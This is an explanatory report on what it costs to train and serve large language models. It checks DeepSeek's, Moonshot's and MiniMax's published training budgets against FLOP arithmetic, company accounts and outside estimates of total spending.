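# Efficiency gains in training and serving large language models: the low-cost Chinese releases and whether their savings generalise

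## What it costs to train and serve a large language model

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, pay a large sum once to train each model, then a small amount each time someone uses it. Since December 2024, Chinese companies, above all DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have released models that come close to the best American ones at a lower reported training cost, a lower price, or both. Investors, chip makers and governments have argued since then about how large the savings are and whether other developers can achieve them. Most of that argument depends on a few quantities and how they multiply together.

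### From text to a trained model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each layer of the standard design, the transformer, has two steps, described in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025). The attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and the feed-forward step then transforms each list separately. Both steps consist mostly of matrix multiplication. The entries of the matrices are the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training.

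Training begins with pretraining. The model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. Developers use both worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers to a problem and the algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

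The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an unusually full account of these stages. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one AI chip used for one hour. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training only 5,000. V3 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. The memory the model needs depends on the total, while the amount of arithmetic depends mostly on the 37 billion in use, called the active parameters.

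### The arithmetic of a training run

Engineers count arithmetic in FLOP, single operations on decimal numbers. When a token passes through the model, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so two FLOP. Working backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again. That makes six, and the cost of a run follows in three lines:

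training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (peak chip rate × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × hourly price

The peak rate is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, utilisation is the share of that rate the run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

The research group Epoch AI applied these formulas to V3 in an analysis of its successor, R1. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If DeepSeek's chip, the Nvidia H800, peaks at 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, as Epoch AI assumed, DeepSeek's reported hours imply a utilisation of about 23%. Because Epoch AI derived the utilisation from those hours, the calculation shows that they are plausible, and if anything a little high, but cannot confirm them independently. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, pretraining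 cost $5.3 million, and the later stages bring the total to the widely quoted $5.6 million.

A developer can save on every factor in the three lines, by using fewer active parameters or fewer tokens, speeding up the chip with less precise numbers, or leaving it idle less often. A lower rent also reduces the bill, but it isn't an efficiency gain. Press estimated that V3 needed 2.5 million GPU-hours and $2.9 million, based on assumptions that work out at about $1.14 per GPU-hour. That is nearly as many hours as DeepSeek reported, at about half the cost.

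The rule of six omits the multiplication of tokens against one another in the attention step, because that work involves no parameters. The ratio of omitted work to counted work, derived from Press's formulas, is the length of the text in tokens divided by six times the length of each token's list of numbers. For a model of the GPT-3 class, with lists of 12,288 numbers and texts of 8,192 tokens, the ratio is about 11%. With lists of 16,000 numbers and texts of 100,000 tokens, the omitted work is about as large as everything the rule counts.

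Differences in units can also mislead, because Press counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, while the rule of six counts them as two. Press's total for V3, 2.9 × 10^24, is close to Epoch AI's figure partly by luck. Press assumes that most of the training used texts of 32,000 tokens, which makes attention roughly two fifths of the total, but DeepSeek extended the model to that length only after pretraining.

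Reinforcement learning needs a separate compute estimate because the model has to generate its training text before it can learn from it. For the main reasoning stage of R1, Epoch AI allowed eight FLOP per active parameter per token: two for generating the text, two for attention over answers averaging 4,000 tokens, and four for learning. With 8,000 training steps, 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question, the total came to 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $1 million. Epoch AI guessed the numbers of questions and answers from DeepSeek's earlier work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that a later peer-reviewed account put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000. Epoch AI's estimate was roughly three times as high, which is probably about the error to expect when the inputs are guesses.

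### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Serving a model means running it for users. The model is no longer learning, so each token takes two FLOP per active parameter instead of the six needed in training, again leaving attention aside. Serving has therefore used as much compute as pretraining once the model has processed three times its training text, which for V3 is about 44 trillion tokens. For a popular model, serving can easily become the larger expense. Taboga estimates that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, handled 58 trillion tokens across all its models in one week of July 2026.

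Reading a prompt and writing the answer are limited by different parts of the hardware. When a chip reads the prompt, it has all the tokens at once, so it can load a block of parameters from memory and apply it to thousands of tokens before loading the next block. Arithmetic speed is the limit at this stage. The chip must write the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For a single user, it has to load every active parameter again for each token, and it performs only two operations with each parameter, so memory speed becomes the limit. If a model has 37 billion active parameters stored at one byte each, and the hardware reads 3 trillion bytes a second, loading the parameters takes about 12 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic takes about a twentieth of a millisecond at the peak rate Epoch AI assumed, so the arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time.

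Providers generate answers for many users at once, so that each load of the parameters serves them all. However, each conversation usually needs its own record of earlier tokens. Attention uses two lists of numbers for each of these tokens: a key, which determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information it contributes. Recomputing them at every step would be wasteful, so the server stores them in the KV cache. The cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read it as well as the parameters.

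Press estimates that the cache for one full-length text holds 20 billion numbers in a GPT-3-class model and between 0.4 and 1.3 trillion in a leading model of 2025, which may be more than the model has parameters. Press finds the top of that range barely plausible and suspects that the largest models recompute some of the material to save memory. Much of the Chinese design work has gone into shrinking this cache. V3 compresses it so much, using a method that requires extra arithmetic, that Epoch AI noted that arithmetic rather than memory becomes the limit on long texts, which is unusual among language models.

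The cost of serving a token is the hourly price of the hardware divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. A chip that rents for $2 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second across all its users generates a million tokens for about 56 cents. The provider sets the list price, which can be close to that cost or well above it.

Price lists still reflect how much work each kind of token takes. DeepSeek's off-peak rates for V4.1 Flash, a September 2026 model, are $0.60 per million output tokens, $0.15 per million fresh input tokens and $0.003 per million input tokens already in its cache (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*). DeepSeek's own operating figures, reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), show that output also takes longer than input. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, and the median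 wait for the first word of an answer was 277 milliseconds. Answers then arrived at roughly 138 tokens a second, so writing 98,000 tokens would take about twelve minutes. Much of the difference is because most of the input came from the cache.

### From DeepSeek V3 to December 2026

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 to little notice outside the field. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on published tests. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for o1. It was also an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its parameters. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, closed 17.0% lower than the previous Friday, a one-day loss of market value that Reuters reported as a record. In Taboga's account, investors took the reported training cost as news about how many chips the industry would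 need. The fall also came during earnings season, and Taboga does not treat it as a measured effect of the release.

If that was the fear, it did not come true. Nvidia's revenue rose to $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, from $44 billion a year earlier, according to Taboga.

DeepSeek itself went on to build larger models. It previewed its V4 series in April 2026, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a top model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, trained on 33 trillion tokens. The rule of six puts its training compute at about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the figure for V3. DeepSeek increased its compute while also finding ways to process long texts much more efficiently. It judged that V4 trailed the leading models by about three to six months.

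Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was a less clear case of a cheap Chinese model. It cost $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but nearly seven times that of R1. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), nearly three times as many as in V3. Moonshot claimed in its launch post (Kimi, 2026) that new designs and data had made training about 2.5 times more efficient than for its predecessor, K2. Liu (2026) reported in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* that the launch had revived the argument about whether Chinese efficiency undermines the case for vast American spending on data centres, though analysts expected demand for compute to keep rising. This time Nvidia's shares fell 4.6% over the days of the release, and the heaviest losses in Taboga's comparison were among rival Chinese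 developers, with Zhipu AI down 35.1%.

By the end of 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot had settled at different ends of the market. DeepSeek was selling V4.1 Flash at a fraction of R1's old price and serving a substantial part of its traffic on Chinese-made Huawei chips. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, launched in October, cost $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

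The capability gap between open-weight and proprietary models had narrowed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days before each open-weight release a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on a common index. The lag was 130 days for R1, 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models on 3 December, 93 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. Companies may have had stronger unreleased models, so these lags are best read as minimums.

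### Four meanings of "generalise"

Whether the savings generalise can mean any of four things, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

Other developers can obtain the savings in serving fairly easily, because anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model. DeepSeek has also published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash. The savings in training are harder to reproduce, because another team has to rebuild the process from a written description, often without the original data, which may matter a great deal. In an essay on progress in AI software, Epoch AI argues that better data probably explains much of the gain that researchers had credited to better algorithms.

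A technique that halves the compute for a small model may save a larger or smaller share for a large one. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about a hundred million times as much compute as the second of those experiments. A small replication can therefore understate a saving as well as overstate it.

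Most efficiency claims are based on reaching the same test score with less compute. These savings may not hold on new tasks, because developers can aim their training data at the kinds of problem that tests contain. Epoch AI thinks this should make us only slightly more sceptical, since models do carry some of their skill over to other work. Moonshot conceded in its launch post for Kimi K3 that the model gave users a noticeably worse experience than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, despite scores close to theirs.

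The hardest question is whether the savings would help a developer trying to advance the frontier. A company that is catching up knows its goal is reachable, can study what others have published, and can train on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation). DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 3% of the training compute, but it required BERT to have been trained first. R1, K3 and K3.1 Pro all arrived after a proprietary model had reached their level, so their developers' spending is evidence about the cost of following. Some of their methods, such as using a mixture of experts to reduce arithmetic, should work just as well for a leading developer, but that developer has no stronger rival model to distil.

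## Developers' own training budgets

Few developers publish what their models cost to train. Among the Chinese companies, DeepSeek has itemised the training costs of V3 and R1, and MiniMax, a Shanghai company, has given the total cost of one stage of training its M1 reasoning model. Both companies used Nvidia H800 chips and converted chip time into dollars at a rental price of about $2 an hour per chip.

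| Model | Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Training R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Training R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
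| MiniMax-M1 | Reinforcement learning | about 260,000 | $534,700 |

### What the V3 figure covers

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek describes the 2,048 chips as its own cluster, so it may not have paid the assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, or any rent at all. Each 50-cent change in that price changes the total by $1.4 million. The number of GPU-hours is more informative than the dollar total because it doesn't depend on the rental price.

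DeepSeek seems to have calculated V3's pre-training GPU-hours rather than measured them. It reports a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on the cluster, and multiplying that rate by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2.664 million. A total calculated this way excludes any time the cluster spent idle or repeating lost work. The omission is probably small for V3, since DeepSeek says the run had no irrecoverable loss spikes (sudden jumps in the model's error) and never had to return to an earlier saved state.

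The $5.6 million total is what it would cost to rent the cluster for about 57 days, not the price of the hardware. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) confuses the two when it describes V3 as trained on $5.6 million worth of processors. Spread over 2,048 chips, that would be about $2,700 each, far below what an H800 sells for.

DeepSeek said that the budget covers only the official training of V3, and not the earlier research or the trial experiments on designs, algorithms and data. Some of the excluded work is described in the same report, where DeepSeek ran test models with and without two of V3's new features and compared training in 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The budget also leaves out the development of V2, the predecessor from which V3 took its attention and mixture-of-experts designs. The 5,000 hours of post-training relied on earlier investment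 too, because DeepSeek used a reasoning model from its R1 series to teach V3. A newcomer who already had V3's design and training methods might be able to repeat the final training run for $5.6 million, but could not have developed them for that amount.

### Checking the hours against the arithmetic

The rule of six puts V3's pretraining at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing by the reported hours gives the average speed of each chip:

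3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second

V3's training ran at about 340 trillion operations a second on each chip. The version of the H800 built for large servers peaks at about 990 trillion on 16-bit numbers, so V3's training achieved roughly 35% of that peak. Epoch AI calculated 23% for the same speed because it assumed a slower version of the chip and divided by the peak for 8-bit numbers, which V3 used for much of its arithmetic. Utilisation percentages from different sources are therefore hard to compare unless each source says which peak it used.

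Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens took 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as V3, as Willison noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*. The rule of six gives Llama about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also 11 times V3's total. Meta's GPUs therefore averaged about 330 trillion operations a second each, almost the same as DeepSeek's. Nearly all of the difference in hours comes from the amount of arithmetic, because Llama uses all 405 billion parameters on every token and V3 uses 37 billion.

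Matching Meta's pace was still an achievement, because a mixture of experts has to move far more data between chips. Epoch AI estimated that sending each token to its eight chosen experts in each of 58 layers moved about 10^20 bytes over the whole run, which would have occupied the cluster's slower network links for more than 11 days. Training needs several such transfers, so without special measures communication alone could have taken longer than the 55 days of pretraining. DeepSeek avoided much of this delay by computing and communicating at the same time. Epoch AI concluded that the real puzzle was why the run cost so much, given how little arithmetic it involved.

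The check can detect a physically impossible figure, but not a moderate understatement. Even at the full 8-bit speed of the faster H800, V3's pretraining would have needed about 460,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reported nearly six times as many. If DeepSeek had used twice the reported hours, its chips would have averaged about 170 trillion operations a second, which is slow but quite possible.

Outsiders can also verify only some of the inputs. Anyone who downloads V3 can count its parameters, and Epoch AI confirmed from the configuration file that the experts hold about 653 billion of the 671 billion. Only DeepSeek knows the number of training tokens, and twice as many would have required twice as much arithmetic. Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reporting, and the ordinary speed of the chips supports that judgement. The calculation cannot be used to estimate spending outside the run,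 because the number of earlier experiments cannot be determined from a finished model.

### Reasoning models built on earlier work

DeepSeek first published a training cost for R1, $294,000, eight months after releasing the model. The figure is in the supplementary material of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that this was on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. An appendix to the preprint of the same work, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks down the $294,000.

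About two thirds of the money went on R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek trained it on 512 chips for about 198 hours, during which its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek then trained R1 in several stages, which took about 80 hours on the same number of chips. Guo and colleagues found that R1 did only slightly better on AIME, at 79.8%. However, it scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model answers general requests, compared with 24.7% for R1-Zero.

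R1 was built on V3's base model, and the chip time behind it comes to about $5.9 million when V3's pretraining and extension to longer texts are included. The reinforcement learning was cheap because the base model was already good, so $294,000 is a poor guide to the cost of training a reasoning model from scratch. DeepSeek also says it first tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips, but gives no cost for those trials.

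The breakdown helps explain why Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about $1 million was too high. Epoch AI estimated that generating the training answers would take seven to eight days, and the reported run for R1-Zero lasted just over eight. But it assumed the run would use the 2,048-chip cluster, which had four times as many chips as DeepSeek used.

DeepSeek's chips may also have worked much more slowly than in pretraining. When it applied the R1-Zero method to a smaller model, DeepSeek used 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or 512 answers per step. Epoch AI had assumed 65,536 for R1-Zero. If R1-Zero also used 512, the rest of Epoch AI's formula gives about 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Spread over 101,000 GPU-hours, that is about 13 trillion operations a second per GPU, a twenty-fifth of the speed in pretraining. Epoch AI had thought utilisation that low unrealistic, but it is less surprising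 for a run that involves generating so much text. The batch size for R1-Zero is a guess, but the example shows why counting FLOP is a much weaker check on reinforcement learning than on pretraining.

MiniMax's budget covers an even narrower part of the work. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) gives a rental cost of $534,700 for three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 GPUs. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours at an implied price of $2.07 an hour, so the figures are consistent. The run used nearly twice as many GPU-hours as all of R1's additional training.

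Before the reinforcement-learning stage, MiniMax trained its existing model, MiniMax-Text-01, on another 7.5 trillion tokens. With 45.9 billion active parameters, this would have taken about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. At V3's speed and price, it would have cost about $3.4 million, more than six times the published $534,700. Neither figure includes the original pretraining of MiniMax-Text-01 or the experiments in which MiniMax compared three reinforcement-learning algorithms on another developer's 32-billion-parameter model. MiniMax was clear that the $534,700 was for reinforcement learning, but quoting it as the cost of M1 leaves out most of the computation.

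The $4.6 million figure for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that Moonshot released in November 2025, is much less well supported than V3's $5.6 million. It is disputed and has no breakdown into chips, hours and stages. It is unclear whether the total includes the pretraining of the underlying K2 model, so the two figures should not be compared as if they covered the same work.

### The figures disappear as the models grow

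By 2026 the leading Chinese developers still published their designs in detail but had stopped publishing their training budgets. The main text of *DeepSeek-V4* gives details such as the number of experts in each layer, the learning rate and the batch size, which reached 94.4 million tokens per step for the larger model, V4-Pro. It does not give GPU-hours, a chip count or a dollar cost.

As a rough illustration, the 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of V4-Pro's pretraining would take about 7.9 million GPU-hours at V3's speed and cost about $16 million at $2 an hour. V4-Flash, the smaller model in the series, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. That comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $4 million on the same assumptions.

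V4-Flash is the better evidence that DeepSeek's methods were still improving. Its pretraining took about a quarter less computation than V3's. In DeepSeek's own tests, its base model scored higher on 17 of 24 benchmarks than the base model of V3.2, a later version of V3 with the same number of active parameters. V4-Flash did worse on the rest, including a coding test where it scored 56.8% against 63.9%. DeepSeek credits the gains to a combination of better designs, data and training methods, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

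The $16 million estimate for V4-Pro could be too high or too low, partly because it assumes the model was trained on H800s. Gordon reports that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train V4. The technical report mentions testing one part of the software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but its main text does not specify which were used to train the model. An Ascend chip may be slower than an H800, and its hourly cost may be quite different.

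Training was also less smooth than for V3. DeepSeek had repeated loss spikes, and returning to an earlier checkpoint did not stop them from recurring. One of its remedies was to choose each token's experts using a slightly older copy of the model. This made training about 20% slower while in use, but DeepSeek used it only for a period after each spike and describes the total overhead as negligible. If it had been on throughout, the estimate would rise to about $19 million.

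The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *DeepSeek V4*, argues that DeepSeek's effort to show that Chinese-made chips were viable probably led to a failed training run that delayed the model by months. This is an inference by outside observers, and they give no cost estimate. If it is right, DeepSeek paid for a substantial amount of chip time that calculations based on the finished model would miss.

Post-training, which was a negligible part of V3's budget, has also grown. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and tool use, then used more than ten of them to train a single final model. If each specialist had needed as many hours as R1's additional training, ten would have cost about $3 million. V4-Pro is larger than R1 and handles much longer texts, so the actual cost could be much higher. DeepSeek also built a system that runs hundreds of thousands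 of isolated computing environments at once, where models can be trained to use software. Much of that work runs on ordinary processors, so a budget in GPU-hours would leave it out.

Moonshot disclosed even less about Kimi K3. It gave no budget in its launch post and left further training details to the technical report. According to the Chinese news outlet Tencent Tech, Moonshot has not revealed the number or type of chips, the GPU-hours or the number of training tokens. Tencent Tech guessed that Moonshot's resources were similar to DeepSeek's, with thousands of chips of the H800's generation but no large installation of Nvidia's newer systems.

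Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency over K2, but this does not show whether the company spent less on training. It could have used the gain to cut spending, or to build a better model for the same money or more. It built a much larger model, with 16 active experts per layer, up from 8 in K2, and 93 layers, up from 61.

K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it needs about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP for each trillion tokens of pretraining. At V3's speed and price, that is about $1 million per trillion tokens, compared with $360,000 for V3. On these assumptions, K3's pretraining would have cost about $15 million if it used as many tokens as V3, or about $33 million if it used as many as V4-Pro.

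## Outside estimates of total spending and the limits of comparison

The final training run is only one of a developer's costs. The developer also pays for earlier experiments and failed runs, for collecting or generating data, and for staff. It has to rent or buy chips for all this work, and more chips to serve the finished model. DeepSeek has published only what its runs cost, so outsiders have had to estimate the rest. The evidence is better for two of its Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), because both disclosed their finances when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

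### Experiments and hardware

Soon after V3's release, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, estimated in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that the experiments for V3's pretraining had probably used two to four times as much compute as the run itself. Those experiments, which DeepSeek's cost figure left out, would add $11 million to $22 million at the GPU rental price DeepSeek assumed. Lambert based his estimate on how laboratories usually work, since DeepSeek had not said how much compute its experiments took. Developers normally test ideas on thousands of small models, with perhaps 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, so that they rarely waste a large run on a design that fails.

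The total depends heavily on how large those small models are. At the common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a thousand models of 1 billion parameters would take about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of V3's pretraining compute. A thousand models of 7 billion parameters would take 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice V3's pretraining compute. Lambert's range is plausible, but an outsider could defend a much lower or higher one. Post-training also needs experiments. Lambert's team fine-tuned about a thousand models while developing the model Tülu 3, and a budget calculated like DeepSeek's would count only the last of them.

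At the $30,000 that Lambert gives as the market price of an H100, buying V3's 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million before servers and networking, 11 times the $5.6 million rental cost of the run. But DeepSeek still had the chips when the run ended. The run used each one for about 1,360 hours, or 4% of a four-year life, and 4% of $61 million is only $2.4 million. The rest of a $5.6 million rent would pay for servers, networking, electricity, idle time and the owner's profit. A company needs the $61 million only if it wants to own such a cluster rather than rent it for two months.

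### What the Hong Kong listings disclosed

Epoch AI compiled the spending of MiniMax and Zhipu from their prospectuses and added figures for Anthropic from press reports.

| US$ million | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Zhipu, January–June 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 | 4,500 |
| Compute for research and development | 142 | 183 | 4,100 |
| Compute for serving | 38 | 9 | 2,700 |
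| Staff | 48 | 72 | 2,900, including other costs |
| Other | 86 | 48 | – |
| Total spending | 314 | 312 | 9,700 |

The Chinese figures are the closest available to audited figures. Epoch AI took revenue, total spending and staff costs from the accountants' reports attached to the prospectuses, and the compute figures from the main text. The Anthropic column is less certain because it relies partly on the company's projections from December 2025.

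Compute for research and development was the largest item at all three companies, making up 42% to 59% of spending. Staff cost much less than compute at MiniMax and Zhipu, but far more than Lambert's figure for DeepSeek. He said the 139 technical authors on DeepSeek's V3 report could easily cost over $10 million a year, and Zhipu spent seven times that on staff in six months. Data costs are harder to find in the accounts. ChinaTalk notes that MiniMax outsources data labelling, so some of that cost probably falls under "other".

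The accounts don't separate final runs from experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the split for Epoch AI. They took each company's research compute bill over a year, estimated the training compute of the models it released, allowing for a one-quarter delay, and converted this to dollars. They estimated that final runs made up 12.3% of Zhipu's $216 million bill and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 9.6% for OpenAI, out of about $5 billion in 2024.

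MiniMax therefore spent about $3.40 on other research compute for every dollar it spent on final runs, while Zhipu spent about $7.10 and OpenAI about $9.40. Lambert's ratio of two to four is at the low end, but he counted only pretraining experiments, while Denain and Wu also include generating synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The $534,700 that MiniMax reported for M1's reinforcement learning was about 0.4% of its annual spending on research compute.

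Only the total in each of these shares comes from company accounts. The cost of the final runs depends on assumptions, including a utilisation of 15% to 35% in pretraining and an hourly price of $1.50 to $3.00. Together, those ranges can change the estimated cost of a pretraining run by a factor of 4.7. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu estimate at $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%.

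The MiniMax figures are also inconsistent. Denain and Wu's $141 million is meant to cover the twelve months to September 2025, but Epoch AI's table gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. If the table is right, MiniMax was spending about $190 million a year, and final runs made up closer to 17% of that. Zhipu's bill covers only fees paid to outside computing services, not the company's own equipment.

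Denain and Wu also asked whether followers need fewer experiments than leaders. A company that can see which methods have worked should be able to spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax's share fits that idea, but Zhipu's is close to OpenAI's. They drew no firm conclusion because they had data on only three companies and the error ranges were wide. The data do show that the two Chinese companies spent several times as much on other research compute as on final runs, so a budget based only on the final runs would cover less than a quarter of their total research compute.

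### SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total investment comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They based their estimate on the number of chips they believed DeepSeek had access to, which was around 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek also had orders for many more H20s, a version made for the Chinese market that is less suited to training.

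The prices are reasonable if the chip count is right, since $1.6 billion for 50,000 chips is $32,000 each, close to the price Lambert used. The $944 million is more plausible as a cost over several years than over one. Over one year of continuous use it would be $2.16 per chip-hour, more than the full rent DeepSeek assumed for V3, but over four years it would be 54 cents. Adding the $1.6 billion for servers and spreading the total over four years gives about $640 million a year. Interconnects gave a similar estimate of about $500 million a year to run DeepSeek, but Lambert had cited Patel's chip count, so the agreement isn't strong confirmation.

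The chip count is much less certain. Lambert quoted estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 chips, counted as equivalents of the older A100. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the 50,000 figure but said it might not be true. SemiAnalysis kept its detailed analysis for a commercial product. "Access" is also a loose term, because DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two used them for trading and serving models as well as research.

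A fleet that large would have been far bigger than V3 required. Over a full year, 50,000 chips provide 438 million GPU-hours, and V3 used 2.8 million, or 0.6%. If DeepSeek's final runs were as small a share of its research compute as OpenAI's, the research attributable to V3 would still take up only about 7% of the fleet's capacity for the year. Either DeepSeek was using most of the chips for other models, serving and trading, or many of them had arrived too late to contribute much to V3. In either case, it would be wrong to treat $1.6 billion as a correction to the $5.6 million figure for V3.

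Patel and colleagues also thought DeepSeek had not yet disclosed R1's compute because the figure would reveal more chips than its public story suggested. That inference now looks doubtful, since the budget DeepSeek later published involved only 512 chips. The budget leaves out earlier experiments, so it doesn't rule out a large fleet, but it gives no support for one either.

Amodei valued the 50,000 chips at about $1 billion and argued that DeepSeek's total spending was therefore "not vastly different" from that of American laboratories. He estimated that the largest of them had two to three times as many chips. The gap looks wider in annual spending. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, excluding serving, which is nearly eight times the $640 million a year implied by SemiAnalysis's figures for DeepSeek.

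### What has to match before two costs can be compared

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good comparison for V3 because both developers published their GPU-hours, on chips of the same generation. Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11.6 times as many as V3's pretraining. By the rule of six, it also needed about 11.1 times as many operations, so the slightly faster pace of DeepSeek's chips explains only about 4% of the gap. The two models were trained on nearly the same number of tokens, so the main difference is in active parameters, with 405 billion for Llama and 37 billion for V3.

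Even this comparison has three mismatches:

- **Number format.** DeepSeek's chips only matched the pace of Meta's, although they can process 8-bit numbers up to twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers Meta used.
- **Release date.** V3 came out five months later. Amodei guessed that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year, and at that rate five months would account for a factor of 1.8.
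- **Capability.** V3 was the stronger model, according to Lambert, so the compute saving at equal capability was probably more than elevenfold.

Dollar comparisons can also mislead if analysts assume different hourly prices. At $2 an hour for both, Llama's training would cost $62 million and V3's $5.6 million, about an 11-fold gap. If one analyst priced Llama at $3 and another priced V3 at $1.50, both within the range Denain and Wu considered normal, the apparent gap would double to about 22-fold.

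In January 2025, people often compared $6 million for DeepSeek with $100 million for an American model, a ratio of about 18. The $100 million usually referred to GPT-4, which OpenAI released 21 months before V3. If Amodei is right that costs fall fourfold each year, those 21 months alone would account for a ratio of about 11.

Amodei offered a closer comparison, writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train and that its training did not involve a larger or more expensive model. If he meant $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 8.9 times as much to train as V3.

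Amodei argued that this was in line with the usual decline in costs. V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and if costs fall fourfold a year, that gap would make it 2.2 to 3.2 times cheaper. (He allowed slightly more, three to four times.) He also judged V3 to be worse by about a factor of two in compute, an allowance he called generous to DeepSeek. With both adjustments, V3 should cost 4.5 to 6.3 times less than Sonnet. The actual ratio could be anywhere from somewhat below 4.5 to about 9, so V3 may have been on trend, or its training may have been up to twice as efficient as the trend predicts.

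Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. He gave no exact cost or breakdown for Sonnet, so we don't know whether his figure covers the same stages as V3's budget or what Anthropic paid per hour. Still, his figure rules out the idea that DeepSeek had matched a model that cost billions to train.

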